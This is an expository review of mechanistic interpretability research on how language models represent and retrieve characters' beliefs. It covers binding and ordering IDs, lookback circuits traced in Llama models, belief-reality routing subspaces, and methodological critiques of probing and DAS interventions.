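Steering can change an answer even if the model does not normally use what the probe found. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested for such use in a case where they could write down the expected intermediate steps. They trained small transformers to give one digit of a number N in base B, where D is the digit's position:

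y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

In base 16, for example, 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, so the answer is 6 for D = 1 and 4 for D = 0. An obvious way to evaluate the formula is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly, and probes at the token for D seemed to confirm that they used this procedure. The probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction.

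The researchers then replaced what the answer's tokens received from the token for D with what they would have received in a donor prompt. Suppose the original problem is N = 100, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 6, and the donor changes only N, to 255, which makes the answer 15. If the answer's tokens received the quotient from the token for D, the swap should change 6 to 15. Donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. Donors that differed only in D changed it to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was readable at the token for D, but the model passed only D from there to the answer's tokens.

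A probe could read some of the intermediate results almost as well before the network was trained as after. A probe can therefore succeed because of the network's architecture and the way it encodes its inputs. Testing the probe with shuffled labels would not reveal this, since a probe on an untrained network could also do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones.

Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the model computes the quotient at the answer's own tokens, and a small arithmetic model is only an analogy for one that reads stories. But the same gap appears in the cup sentence, where Steele and colleagues could read the frame at the colour word even though it did not control the answer there. To show that a model uses a belief that can be read from its activations, researchers have to trace that belief through the computation that produces the answer, as Prakash and colleagues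 (2026) do for one retrieval circuit in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

### Damaging a few weights

A different claim is that a tiny set of a model's weights carries its theory of mind, meaning its ability to attribute mental states. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for such weights in 15 models. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They estimated how much each weight matters to false-belief tasks and their controls from the average of its squared gradient, which indicates how sharply the model's error would rise if the weight changed.
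2. They took the highest-ranking weights, at most 5 in every 100,000, and removed from the list those that also ranked highly for ordinary web text.
3. They replaced each remaining weight with the average of the other weights in its matrix.

In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on false-belief questions about a mislabelled container fell from 66% to 32%, and accuracy on those about a moved object fell from 48% to 20%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

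The damage extended beyond false beliefs. In one control story nobody moves the object, so a model can answer correctly without distinguishing belief from reality. Accuracy on this control fell in 12 of the 14 models that use rotary position embedding, a method that encodes word positions by rotating the queries and keys in attention. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the mislabelled-container test rose from 87.5% to 96%, but accuracy on the control in which the character looks inside fell from 41% to 17%. Most of the models also got worse at repeating a text word for word and at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.14 to 7.46.

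Wu and colleagues trace the damage to attention. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token when they have little to retrieve. The altered weights widened the angle between queries and that token's key from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and attention shifted to the wrong words. Jamba, the only model in the study without rotary position embedding, got slightly better at the tasks after the same change.

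In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that false-belief tasks depend on attention finding the right words, as copying does. The comparison with random weights is also too weak, because most weights matter little to any task. A better comparison would be with an equally small set of weights that the same method selected for copying. If damaging that set harmed false-belief answers just as much, the original weights would have no special connection with beliefs.

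## How does a model retrieve what a character believes?

To answer a question about Anna's belief, a model has to match the question to a mark that ties "blue" to Anna. Prakash and colleagues found such marks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and traced how the model uses them. They built on studies of simpler texts that pair people with places or boxes with objects, without involving beliefs.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

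Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a binding ID, and adds a vector for this label to what it stores at each word:

vector at "Alice" = e(Alice) + p₁  vector at "France" = a(France) + c₁

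vector at "Bob" = e(Bob) + p₂  vector at "Thailand" = a(Thailand) + c₂

The vectors p₁ and c₁ can differ, but both stand for ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the IDs of the two countries should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ from many examples, added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". Accuracy in LLaMA-30B fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the IDs of the two people instead had the same effect. When they swapped both pairs, accuracy returned to at least 97%, because the IDs matched again. Using random vectors had almost no effect.

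*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that such labels encode order of mention. If a text puts coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H, the boxes have the first, second and third ordering IDs respectively. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction separated boxes by their order, regardless of their names. When the researchers moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and after further steps it named later objects. Its answers sometimes skipped or repeated an object, which suggests that each ordering ID covers a range of values.

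An ordering ID marks an item's place among items of the same kind, not its position in the text, so Box M is the second box however many words come before it. Another of Feng and Steinhardt's results also fits this distinction. When they changed the positions that attention assigns to the finished vectors, the model still paired the same people and countries. The label was already part of each vector, so changing the vector's position didn't change the label.

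### The parts of a lookback

Prakash and colleagues describe a general way of using such labels, which they call a lookback. It has four parts:

- The **source reference** is a label at an early token, such as the ordering ID at a character's name.
- The **address** is a copy of that label at a second token, which holds the information the model may need later.
- The **payload** is that information, stored next to the address in the same vector.
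- The **pointer** is another copy of the label, at a later token where the model needs the payload.

A diagram of a lookback has the source on the left, the address and payload together in the middle, and the pointer on the right. Solid arrows run from the source to the address and to the pointer. A dotted arrow runs from the pointer back to the address, and the payload returns along it. In an attention head, the pointer supplies the query, the address supplies the key, and the payload travels through the value-output path. The pointer and address can differ, as long as the head's weights turn them into a matching query and key.

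A transformer reads from left to right, so a question that follows a story can't affect how the model processes the story. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks for this reason. A model can label information as it reads the story, then select the relevant label once it reads the question.

### From Bob's beer to Carla's coffee

Interchange interventions require closely matched pairs of stories, which existing false-belief tests lack, so Prakash and colleagues wrote their own dataset, CausalToM. In one story, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of such questions correctly. Smaller models often failed, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 35% correctly.

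Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers with two lookbacks in a row.

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference | ordering IDs of characters and containers | ordering ID of the drink |
| Address, at each drink word | copies of the character's and container's IDs | copy of the drink's ID |
| Pointer, at the last token | IDs of Carla and the cup: second, second | ID of the drink: second |
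| Payload | ID of the drink: second | the word "coffee" |

The payload of the first lookback becomes the pointer of the second. After the first lookback, the last token encodes only that the answer is the second drink, and the model needs the second lookback to retrieve the name of that drink.

The layers at which interventions worked give the order of events in the 80-layer model:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the names and containers carry their ordering IDs.
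2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink word carries the IDs of its character and container, along with its own.
3. By layer 34, the IDs of Carla and the cup have reached the last token, by way of their mentions in the question. The binding lookback then retrieves the drink's ID, which the last token holds in layers 34 to 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback retrieves "coffee".

The match could work as in this toy example, where 1 stands for "first" and −1 for "second". The address at "beer" is (1, 1), for Bob and the bottle, and the address at "coffee" is (−1, −1), for Carla and the cup. A question about Carla and the cup creates the pointer (−1, −1). Its dot product is 2 with the address at "coffee" and −2 with the address at "beer", so the softmax gives "coffee" 98% of the attention. A question about Carla and the bottle creates the pointer (−1, 1), whose dot product with each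 address is 0. Neither drink matches, and the right answer is "unknown". The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues wrote out for the two lookbacks has no step that produces this answer, so the model must have some other way of detecting that nothing matched.

The vector at "coffee" is close to an explicit record, because it combines the drink with labels for Carla and the cup in a form that attention can use. But the vector records only who put what where, and doesn't mark this as a belief. CausalToM doesn't require such a mark, because its characters never have false beliefs. Carla either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it.

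### An answer that neither prompt gives

In the most telling experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied only the last token's vector from a run on a donor story into a run on the original story above, one layer at a time. The model answers "coffee" for the original story. The donor story mentions Carla and the cup first, and she fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea".

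When researchers copied the donor's vector anywhere in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. By then, the vector contained the donor's answer.

Bob's beer is the wrong answer to both prompts, but it is the answer an ordering ID would produce. Tea is the first drink in the donor story, so the copied vector carries the label "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the vector had contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had identified Carla and the cup by name, the model would have found her drink in the original story and answered "coffee".

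From this experiment alone, the vector could be carrying the ordering ID of Carla, the cup or the drink, because all three come first in the donor and any of their IDs would lead to "beer". Prakash and colleagues conclude that the vector carries the drink's ID in these layers because the other two IDs have already arrived and been used by about layer 34.

Two more experiments tested the earlier steps. In the first, the donor run used the same story with its two sentences swapped. The researchers replaced the vector at each drink word with the vector at the same word in the donor run. This changed the words' labels but not the words themselves, yet replacing the vectors in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

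The second experiment exchanged the ordering IDs at the names and containers. This alone had little effect on the answer. In the toy version, the exchange changes both the pointer for Carla and the cup and the address at "coffee" from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the two still match. When the researchers held the drink words at their original values, the address at "coffee" stayed at (−1, −1). The new pointer matched "beer" instead, and the answer changed to "beer". A single stored record of Carla's belief would not explain why the exchange has much effect only when one of the two copies of the IDs is held fixed.

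For some of these steps, the researchers also searched for a subspace that carried the label. Their method selects directions from a fixed set, whereas DAS learns a rotation. Swapping only this subspace worked about as well as swapping the whole vector at the last token.

### Other models and other stories

All these experiments used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found the same sequence of steps. They swapped only whole vectors in these two models, because searching for subspaces would have required too much computation. Qwen also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

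The evidence from BigToM, the dataset with Noor and the oat milk, is more limited because its stories are harder to match, but it does include false beliefs. The researchers took two unrelated stories. In one, the answer was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities. In the other, it was "thrilling plot", the first of two. Copying the last token's vector from the plot story into the milk story, in layers 33 to 51, made Llama-3-70B answer "oat milk", the first possibility in the milk story. A label meaning "first" therefore carried over between stories that shared only their structure.

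However, the subspaces that held these labels in BigToM differed considerably from those in CausalToM. The model seems to use the same procedure in both datasets but to store the labels differently, so a researcher who found the labels in one kind of story could not expect to read them from the same subspace in another.

### When one character can see another

A second kind of CausalToM story adds a statement such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, although the label at "coffee" links the drink to Carla. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback for these stories, in which it creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as the address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as the pointer. The payload then lets the model use what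 Carla knows to answer a question about Bob.

To test this, researchers paired an original story, in which a character could not see the other character's actions and the answer was therefore "unknown", with a donor story in which the character could see them. They copied vectors from the donor story into the original at the visibility sentence, at the question and answer tokens, or at both.

| Vectors copied from the donor | Layers in which the answer changed |
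|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onward |

Before layer 24, the question tokens have not yet received the pointer, so a change at the visibility sentence reaches both copies. After layer 31, the payload has reached the question, and the visibility sentence no longer matters. Between these layers, changing only the sentence creates a new address that doesn't match the question's old pointer, and changing only the question creates a new pointer that doesn't match the old address, so the answer changes only if both are changed together.

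This is direct evidence that the computation depends on two parts of the text at once, but it is less specific about how they interact. Suppose several heads carried the information from the sentence to the question, some in layer 25 and others in layer 30. Changing only the sentence at layer 27 would be too late to affect the layer 25 heads, and changing only the question at layer 27 would miss what the layer 30 heads add. Changing both would still work, even if no pointer had to match an address.

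It is also uncertain what the payload encodes. Prakash and colleagues think it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let the model look up that character's drink. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Blocking attention to both the first visibility sentence and the sentence about the watched character's action did lasting damage, so the payload seems to depend on information from there. With only two characters, though, "Carla" and "the other one" refer to the same person, so the payload could encode either. Stories with three characters could distinguish the two, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about who saw what in them.

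The model does not need this step when a text states a belief outright, as the cup sentence does, because it does not have to work out what anyone saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes a route without a lookback. It is unclear what determines which lookback a question triggers. One candidate is a set of middle-layer heads that Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found to track divergence between a representation and the current state of the world.

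### Changing the query and the key

Changing the query and the key inside an attention head would test the match more directly. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, did this for a task without beliefs. In the task, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model must name what R now contains, which is the sock.

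Oh and Demberg found that a model keeps its original pairing of the three boxes with their contents when it reads about the swap. It changes the pointer when the question arrives, so a question about Box R retrieves what Box S first contained. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for 38 random heads.

One group of these heads determined where attention went. The researchers estimated the difference between two binding IDs in the group's queries and keys, then used it to change the ID encoded in either the queries or the keys. The table gives the share of cases in which the heads' strongest attention moved to the other box's ID.

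| Change in Gemma-2-9B | Focus moved |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% |
| Query only | 47% |
| Keys only | 31% |
| Query and keys | 12% |

Changing one end redirected attention, but changing both mostly cancelled the effect. Only a comparison between the two ends would produce this pattern. Feng and Steinhardt found the same pattern in the model's answers.

The pattern was much weaker in Gemma-3-12B and different in the Llama models. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, changing the keys redirected attention, changing the query did little, and changing both still redirected it. The test assumes that an ID is a fixed vector added to the rest of the representation, so it may have missed a pointer that these models store differently. Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with a larger Llama model, but the clearest evidence for matching comes from a different model family.

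### What happens when the facts change

Tracking beliefs often requires tracking changes, such as Anne moving the marble. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. Probes trained on CodeLlama-13B's representation of the last token of the prompt were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box the question named, where guessing would give 50%. They identified which box an object was in less than 30% of the time, where guessing would give about 12%. The model seems to gather information about a box when asked about it, rather than keep a running list of what is in all seven.

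For objects put into a box, the model uses a chain of four groups of heads:

1. Early heads at the box's name gather the position of the object.
2. Heads at the box's name in the question collect this position from the earlier mention.
3. Heads at the last token collect it from the question.
4. Later heads at the last token use it to find the object and raise its score.

The last step is an answer lookback. The model uses the same chain of steps, with partly different attention heads, for objects that were in the box from the start. Both versions pass on the ordering ID in much the same subspace.

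Removal works differently. The model marks the removed object with a tag that makes it a less likely answer. The part of the tag that affects the answer doesn't encode which box the object left, so the object becomes less likely whichever box the question asks about. If the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. But when asked what Box 3 contains, CodeLlama-13B left out the hat 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. When the researchers erased the tag in these failures, the models included the hat in about 60% of cases or more.

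A tag like this would cause problems for tracking beliefs, which Tang and colleagues did not study. Someone who left the room before the hat was removed still thinks the hat is in the box, so the model has to keep the hat available as an answer.

### Retrieval by more than position

The labels "first" and "second" are enough to tell two drinks apart. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of 20 pairs and found that retrieval by order works well only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs.

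They found two further kinds of pointer. In a short version of their test, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. Copying the last token's vector from the donor can have three results:

- "Jam" means that the pointer was positional, because jam is second in the original.
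- "Ale" means that it was lexical: it contained "Ann", and Ann loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" means that it was reflexive, pointing to the donor's answer itself.

A model needs something like the reflexive pointer to answer "Who loves tea?", even though the pointer seems redundant. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because attention only looks back. To check that a copied vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers took it from a donor prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. The model output "cod" when they copied the vector one layer after retrieval, but not when they copied it before retrieval, because the earlier vector pointed to a word that wasn't in the prompt.

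A simple formula combines the three pointers to give a score for item i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers select, and the w's are weights learned from the model's behaviour. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ is largest for items in the middle. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise. On one task in Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly below one that gave every item the same probability.

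These results limit what we can conclude from the "beer" experiment. A lexical pointer to Carla or the cup would have produced "coffee", so the model clearly relied mainly on position in that story. But the story had only two drinks, so each was at one end of the list, where position works best. In a story with twenty characters, the same model might rely more on names.

Labels can also have more than one dimension. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the answers formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector lay in the cell for Jose's current home, and fell as the researchers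 moved the vector away. The address in the binding lookback similarly combines a character and a container.

How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. All the models that Prakash and colleagues traced use rotary position embedding in every layer. Some newer models use different position settings in different layers, or use no position embedding in some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the test with 20 pairs on 22 models and found that position was the most common kind of pointer in every model of the older design and in none of the newer ones. Among the answers that one of the three pointers could explain, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4.

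To check that the design was responsible, they compared small models that differed only in how they handled attention and position. Limiting attention to nearby words in half the layers did not reduce the models' use of order. When they also removed position information from the other half, the ratio of positional to other pointers fell from 0.30 to 0.14. A newer model could therefore still find Carla's drink with a pointer and an address, but the label they share would more often be her name than her place in the story.

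## Where does a model separate belief from reality?

The CausalToM stories never give a character a false belief, so a model can answer questions about them without keeping belief apart from reality. The cup sentence does require this separation. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* looks for the separation in models from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2) and describes a mechanism with two parts. A value slot, a small subspace at the colour word, holds the colour. A router, a small subspace at the last token of the question, selects whether the model reads out Anna's colour or the real one.

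### Ruling out copying and recency

A model could seem to track beliefs by repeating the only colour in the prompt, or the latest one. Steele and colleagues therefore use prompts with two colours in random order. In one type of prompt, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model then completes "Carol thinks the cup is".

A model that always repeats the last colour is right whenever Carol saw the second painter and wrong whenever she saw the first. Its overall accuracy is 0.50, and the gap in accuracy between the two orders is 1. A model that tracks what Carol saw has no gap. Qwen2.5-3B reached an accuracy of 0.87, but its gap of 0.28 suggests that it partly relied on which colour came last. Three models from different families, each with about 7 billion parameters, solved the task in either order, so the researchers ran their interventions on models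 of at least that size.

The other main kind of prompt resembles the cup sentence. It states what Anna believes and what colour the cup really is, then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Base models tended to repeat the last colour here too, so the researchers put a few solved examples first. These used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so that the models couldn't learn to copy whatever colour followed "believes". With these examples, the models gave the believed colour for 82 to 100% of belief questions and the real colour for at most 3%. When the prompt ended with just "The cup is", they mostly gave the real colour.

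### Asserted and derived beliefs

A text can state Anna's belief, as the cup sentence does, or leave the model to infer it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues call these asserted and derived beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter the character saw changed the derived belief in 99% of cases. When the text asserted the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral-7B's.

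What a character saw can also conflict with what the text says the character believes. In a test of GPT-4o mini, the prompt stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone repainting the object. If the character saw the repainting, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. When the prompt restated the belief after a repainting that the character had seen, the model always returned to the stated colour. So the model didn't simply follow the latest colour, and it didn't always put what the character saw above what the text stated.

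To find out whether both kinds of belief end up in the same form, the researchers used DAS to learn one eight-dimensional subspace that controls answers about asserted beliefs and another that controls answers about derived ones. They then applied each subspace to the other kind of belief and calculated

transfer = (effect on the other answer − random effect) / (effect on its own answer − random effect)

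where the random effect is that of a random subspace of the same size. Suppose swaps within a subspace change its own kind of answer in every case and the other kind in 80% of cases, while random swaps change nothing. The transfer is then 0.80. The actual figures for base models ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was less symmetrical, with 0.47 from asserted to derived and 0.89 in the other direction.

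The two subspaces partly overlap. Their three closest pairs of directions are 54 to 58 degrees apart, and the rest are almost perpendicular. The model seems to use a similar code for the colour in both cases, although only a derived belief requires it to work out what the character saw. Steele and colleagues attribute that step to the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues traced. However, they tested it only by changing the text, and they note in their summary that the work does not tie the step to particular attention heads.

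### One code for both frames' colours

In the same transfer test, a subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief also had a large effect on answers about the real cup. This suggests that the models don't store believed and real colours in different directions. Transfer between the two frames was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-14B with materials instead of colours, it was 0.94.

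The value slot therefore controls which colour the model gives, but not whose colour it is. Transfer may be high only because "blue" is the same word in both clauses. The residual stream carries a word's identity from the first layer, and a subspace that encodes which colour word is present would work equally well in either clause. The slot would then be the model's ordinary code for a colour word rather than a special place for attributed values. The conclusion that the slot lacks a usable frame tag would still hold.

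### Why a probe can still read the frame

A linear probe at the colour word nonetheless distinguishes the belief clause from the reality clause perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both results can hold because the probe can use the whole activation, which has thousands of dimensions, while the value slot has only eight.

Suppose the activation at a colour word consisted of two numbers. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 in a belief clause and −1 in a reality clause. In the cup sentence, "blue" has the activation (1, 1) and "red" has (−1, −1). Switching the first number between 1 and −1 changes the colour in either clause without affecting the second number. A probe that reads the second number can therefore always identify the type of clause, even though the subspace that controls the colour does not encode it.

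Information that can be read from a model's activations sometimes has no effect on its output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model whose activations clearly encode the moral framing of a prompt, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. In the cup sentence, however, the frame information at the colour word is probably useful. Because the two colours share a code, attention needs something else to find "blue" rather than "red" when the question is about Anna. A mark for the clause could serve as the address in a lookback. The experiments on the value slot do not test this, because they leave the rest of the activation unchanged. A direct test would erase the clause information at both colour words, keep the slot intact, and check whether the model could still answer.

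### Selecting the frame at the end of the question

The router experiments change the last token of the question instead of the colour words. Suppose the original prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, and ends with "The cup is". The model answers "red". A donor prompt states another character's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as Ben's belief that a hat is green. The researchers copy a small part of the donor's activation at the last token into the original run. The answer then indicates what that part contained:

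- "Green" would mean that it carried the donor's colour.
- "Red" would mean that it had no effect.
- "Blue" would mean that it selected the belief frame, and that the model then retrieved the believed colour from its own prompt.

The model answered "blue", not the donor's colour, in every test case. In the reverse experiment, where the original question was about Anna's belief and the donor was about reality, the answer changed from "blue" to "red" every time. This held in all three model families, with 90 test items for each model. On average, the selected colour had a probability of about 0.99, while the donor's colour stayed below 0.08.

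The donor prompt doesn't mention blue, so later layers must have obtained that colour from the original prompt.

Steele and colleagues learned separate routers for belief and reality, then tested whether each could do the other's work.

| Transfer between frames | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Routers (larger of the two directions) | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

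All the router figures are below 0.30, the limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two routers are also nearly orthogonal, with their closest directions 74 to 79 degrees apart. The model therefore does not seem to use a single axis with belief at one end and reality at the other. The low transfer is stronger evidence for this than the angle, because two random subspaces in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

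In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not specific to one verb. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may act as the pointer in a lookback. Testing this would require changing the queries and keys inside attention heads, as Oh and Demberg did for boxes and their contents.

### Removing a router

Copying activations into a model can produce effects that never occur in a normal run, so the researchers also ran prompts without a donor and ablated the router by setting its part of the last token's activation to zero. The table gives the share of correct answers.

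| Model | Question about | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Removing a mismatched router or a random eight-dimensional subspace had little effect.

A fall from 0.956 to 0.000 can occur even if those eight dimensions contain only part of the mechanism, because removing any one of the steps an answer depends on can destroy it. To answer the question about Anna, the model has to keep both colours, select her frame and retrieve the matching colour, so it fails without the selection even if the other steps still work.

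A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a question about Anna's belief produces a signal of 3 for belief and 1 for reality, and the model retrieves the colour with the stronger signal. Removing the belief signal leaves 0 for belief and 1 for reality, so the model answers with the real colour, "red". A question about reality produces signals of 1 for belief and 3 for reality, so removing the reality signal makes the model answer with the believed colour, "blue". Removing the weaker signal changes neither answer.

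The observed errors fit this explanation, because the answers shifted towards the other frame's colour. If the removal had destroyed the colour information, we would not expect the answers to favour the other colour in the prompt. The model could evidently still retrieve a colour, but it retrieved the one from the wrong frame.

### Could the search have created the mechanism?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues argue that a search like DAS can succeed too easily. They prove that if the mapping from activations to an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer retains all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

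Roughly, the activation still identifies the whole prompt, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and then produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one of two friends gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. With nonlinear mappings, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after a model was fully trained.

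Steele and colleagues reply that they use only linear subspaces and compare every effect with that of random subspaces. They argue that a mere fit would not produce the transfer of the value slot between frames or the lack of transfer between the routers. They also cite the results of removing the routers.

#### How far linearity helps

The theorem doesn't apply when the search is restricted to linear subspaces, because it needs more flexible mappings. The restriction is also reasonable for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of researchers finding a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

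Even a linear search can exaggerate what a model does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to find a single direction at each of 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, copying only that direction changed the answer significantly more than copying the whole activation. This can happen because the rest of the activation can counteract the direction's effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation rather than maximize the effect.

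*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how replacing part of an activation can change a model's answer even when replacing the whole activation has no effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for belief and 0 for reality, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is always 0 in normal runs.

1. The original activation is (0, 0), and the donor's is (1, 0). Copying the whole donor activation changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same.
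2. DAS can instead choose the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Copying only the part along this direction gives (0.5, 0.5).
3. The second number has changed from 0 to 0.5, so the answer may change too.

Comparing the learned subspace with a random one does not rule this out, because nobody trained the random subspace to affect the answer. Removing the learned subspace is a better test but not a conclusive one. In the same example, removing the diagonal part from an ordinary belief prompt changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). This also alters the second number and may change the answer, even though the model never uses the diagonal direction.

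As a reference, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole activation at the same place, because nothing about that intervention is learned. For the cup sentence, researchers could ask about Anna's belief in one run and about reality in another, using the same story, and copy the whole last-token activation from one run to the other. This would show how much of the router's effect the model itself produces there.

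#### Transfer, templates and new words

The value slot's transfer is good evidence that its subspace is not just an accidental fit. The researchers trained the subspace on one frame and applied it to the other without retraining, and an accidental solution for belief questions would probably not have worked there. The lack of transfer between the routers is weaker evidence, because two accidental solutions would also be unlikely to work in each other's place.

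All these tests used a few sentence templates and a small set of names, objects and colours, and the test prompts were new combinations of the same words. This matters because the nonlinear mappings that Sutter and colleagues learned for the task with two friends failed when the training and test prompts used different names. The experiment with materials reproduced the value slot result with other words, but applying a subspace trained on some colours to others would be a stronger test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were accurate enough on both questions in only one of five samples of prompts, while Qwen2.5-14B was accurate enough in all five.

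#### The control that failed

Inserting the belief frame into a question that is already about Anna's belief should not change the answer. In the Qwen models, it changed some answers. In Mistral, 66.7% of answers stayed the same, compared with 63.3% after a random intervention, so the test could not show whether the router worked as intended.

Steele and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen to donor activations that differ slightly from the model's usual activations for such questions. This is plausible, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found such shifts with several common methods, including DAS. But that paper also shows that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the model's behaviour in another, so the failure could still matter even if this explanation is correct.

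The control would also have helped to settle what the router's signal to later layers means. It could mean "use the belief frame" or "use the other frame". The prompts contain only two relevant colours, so if the model would otherwise answer with the real colour, either signal would switch the answer to the colour Anna believes. On a question already about Anna's belief, the first signal should preserve that answer and the second should switch it to the real colour. The removal experiment favours "use the belief frame", because ordinary belief questions depended on the router even though they required no switch. This inference depends on how reliable the removal experiment is.

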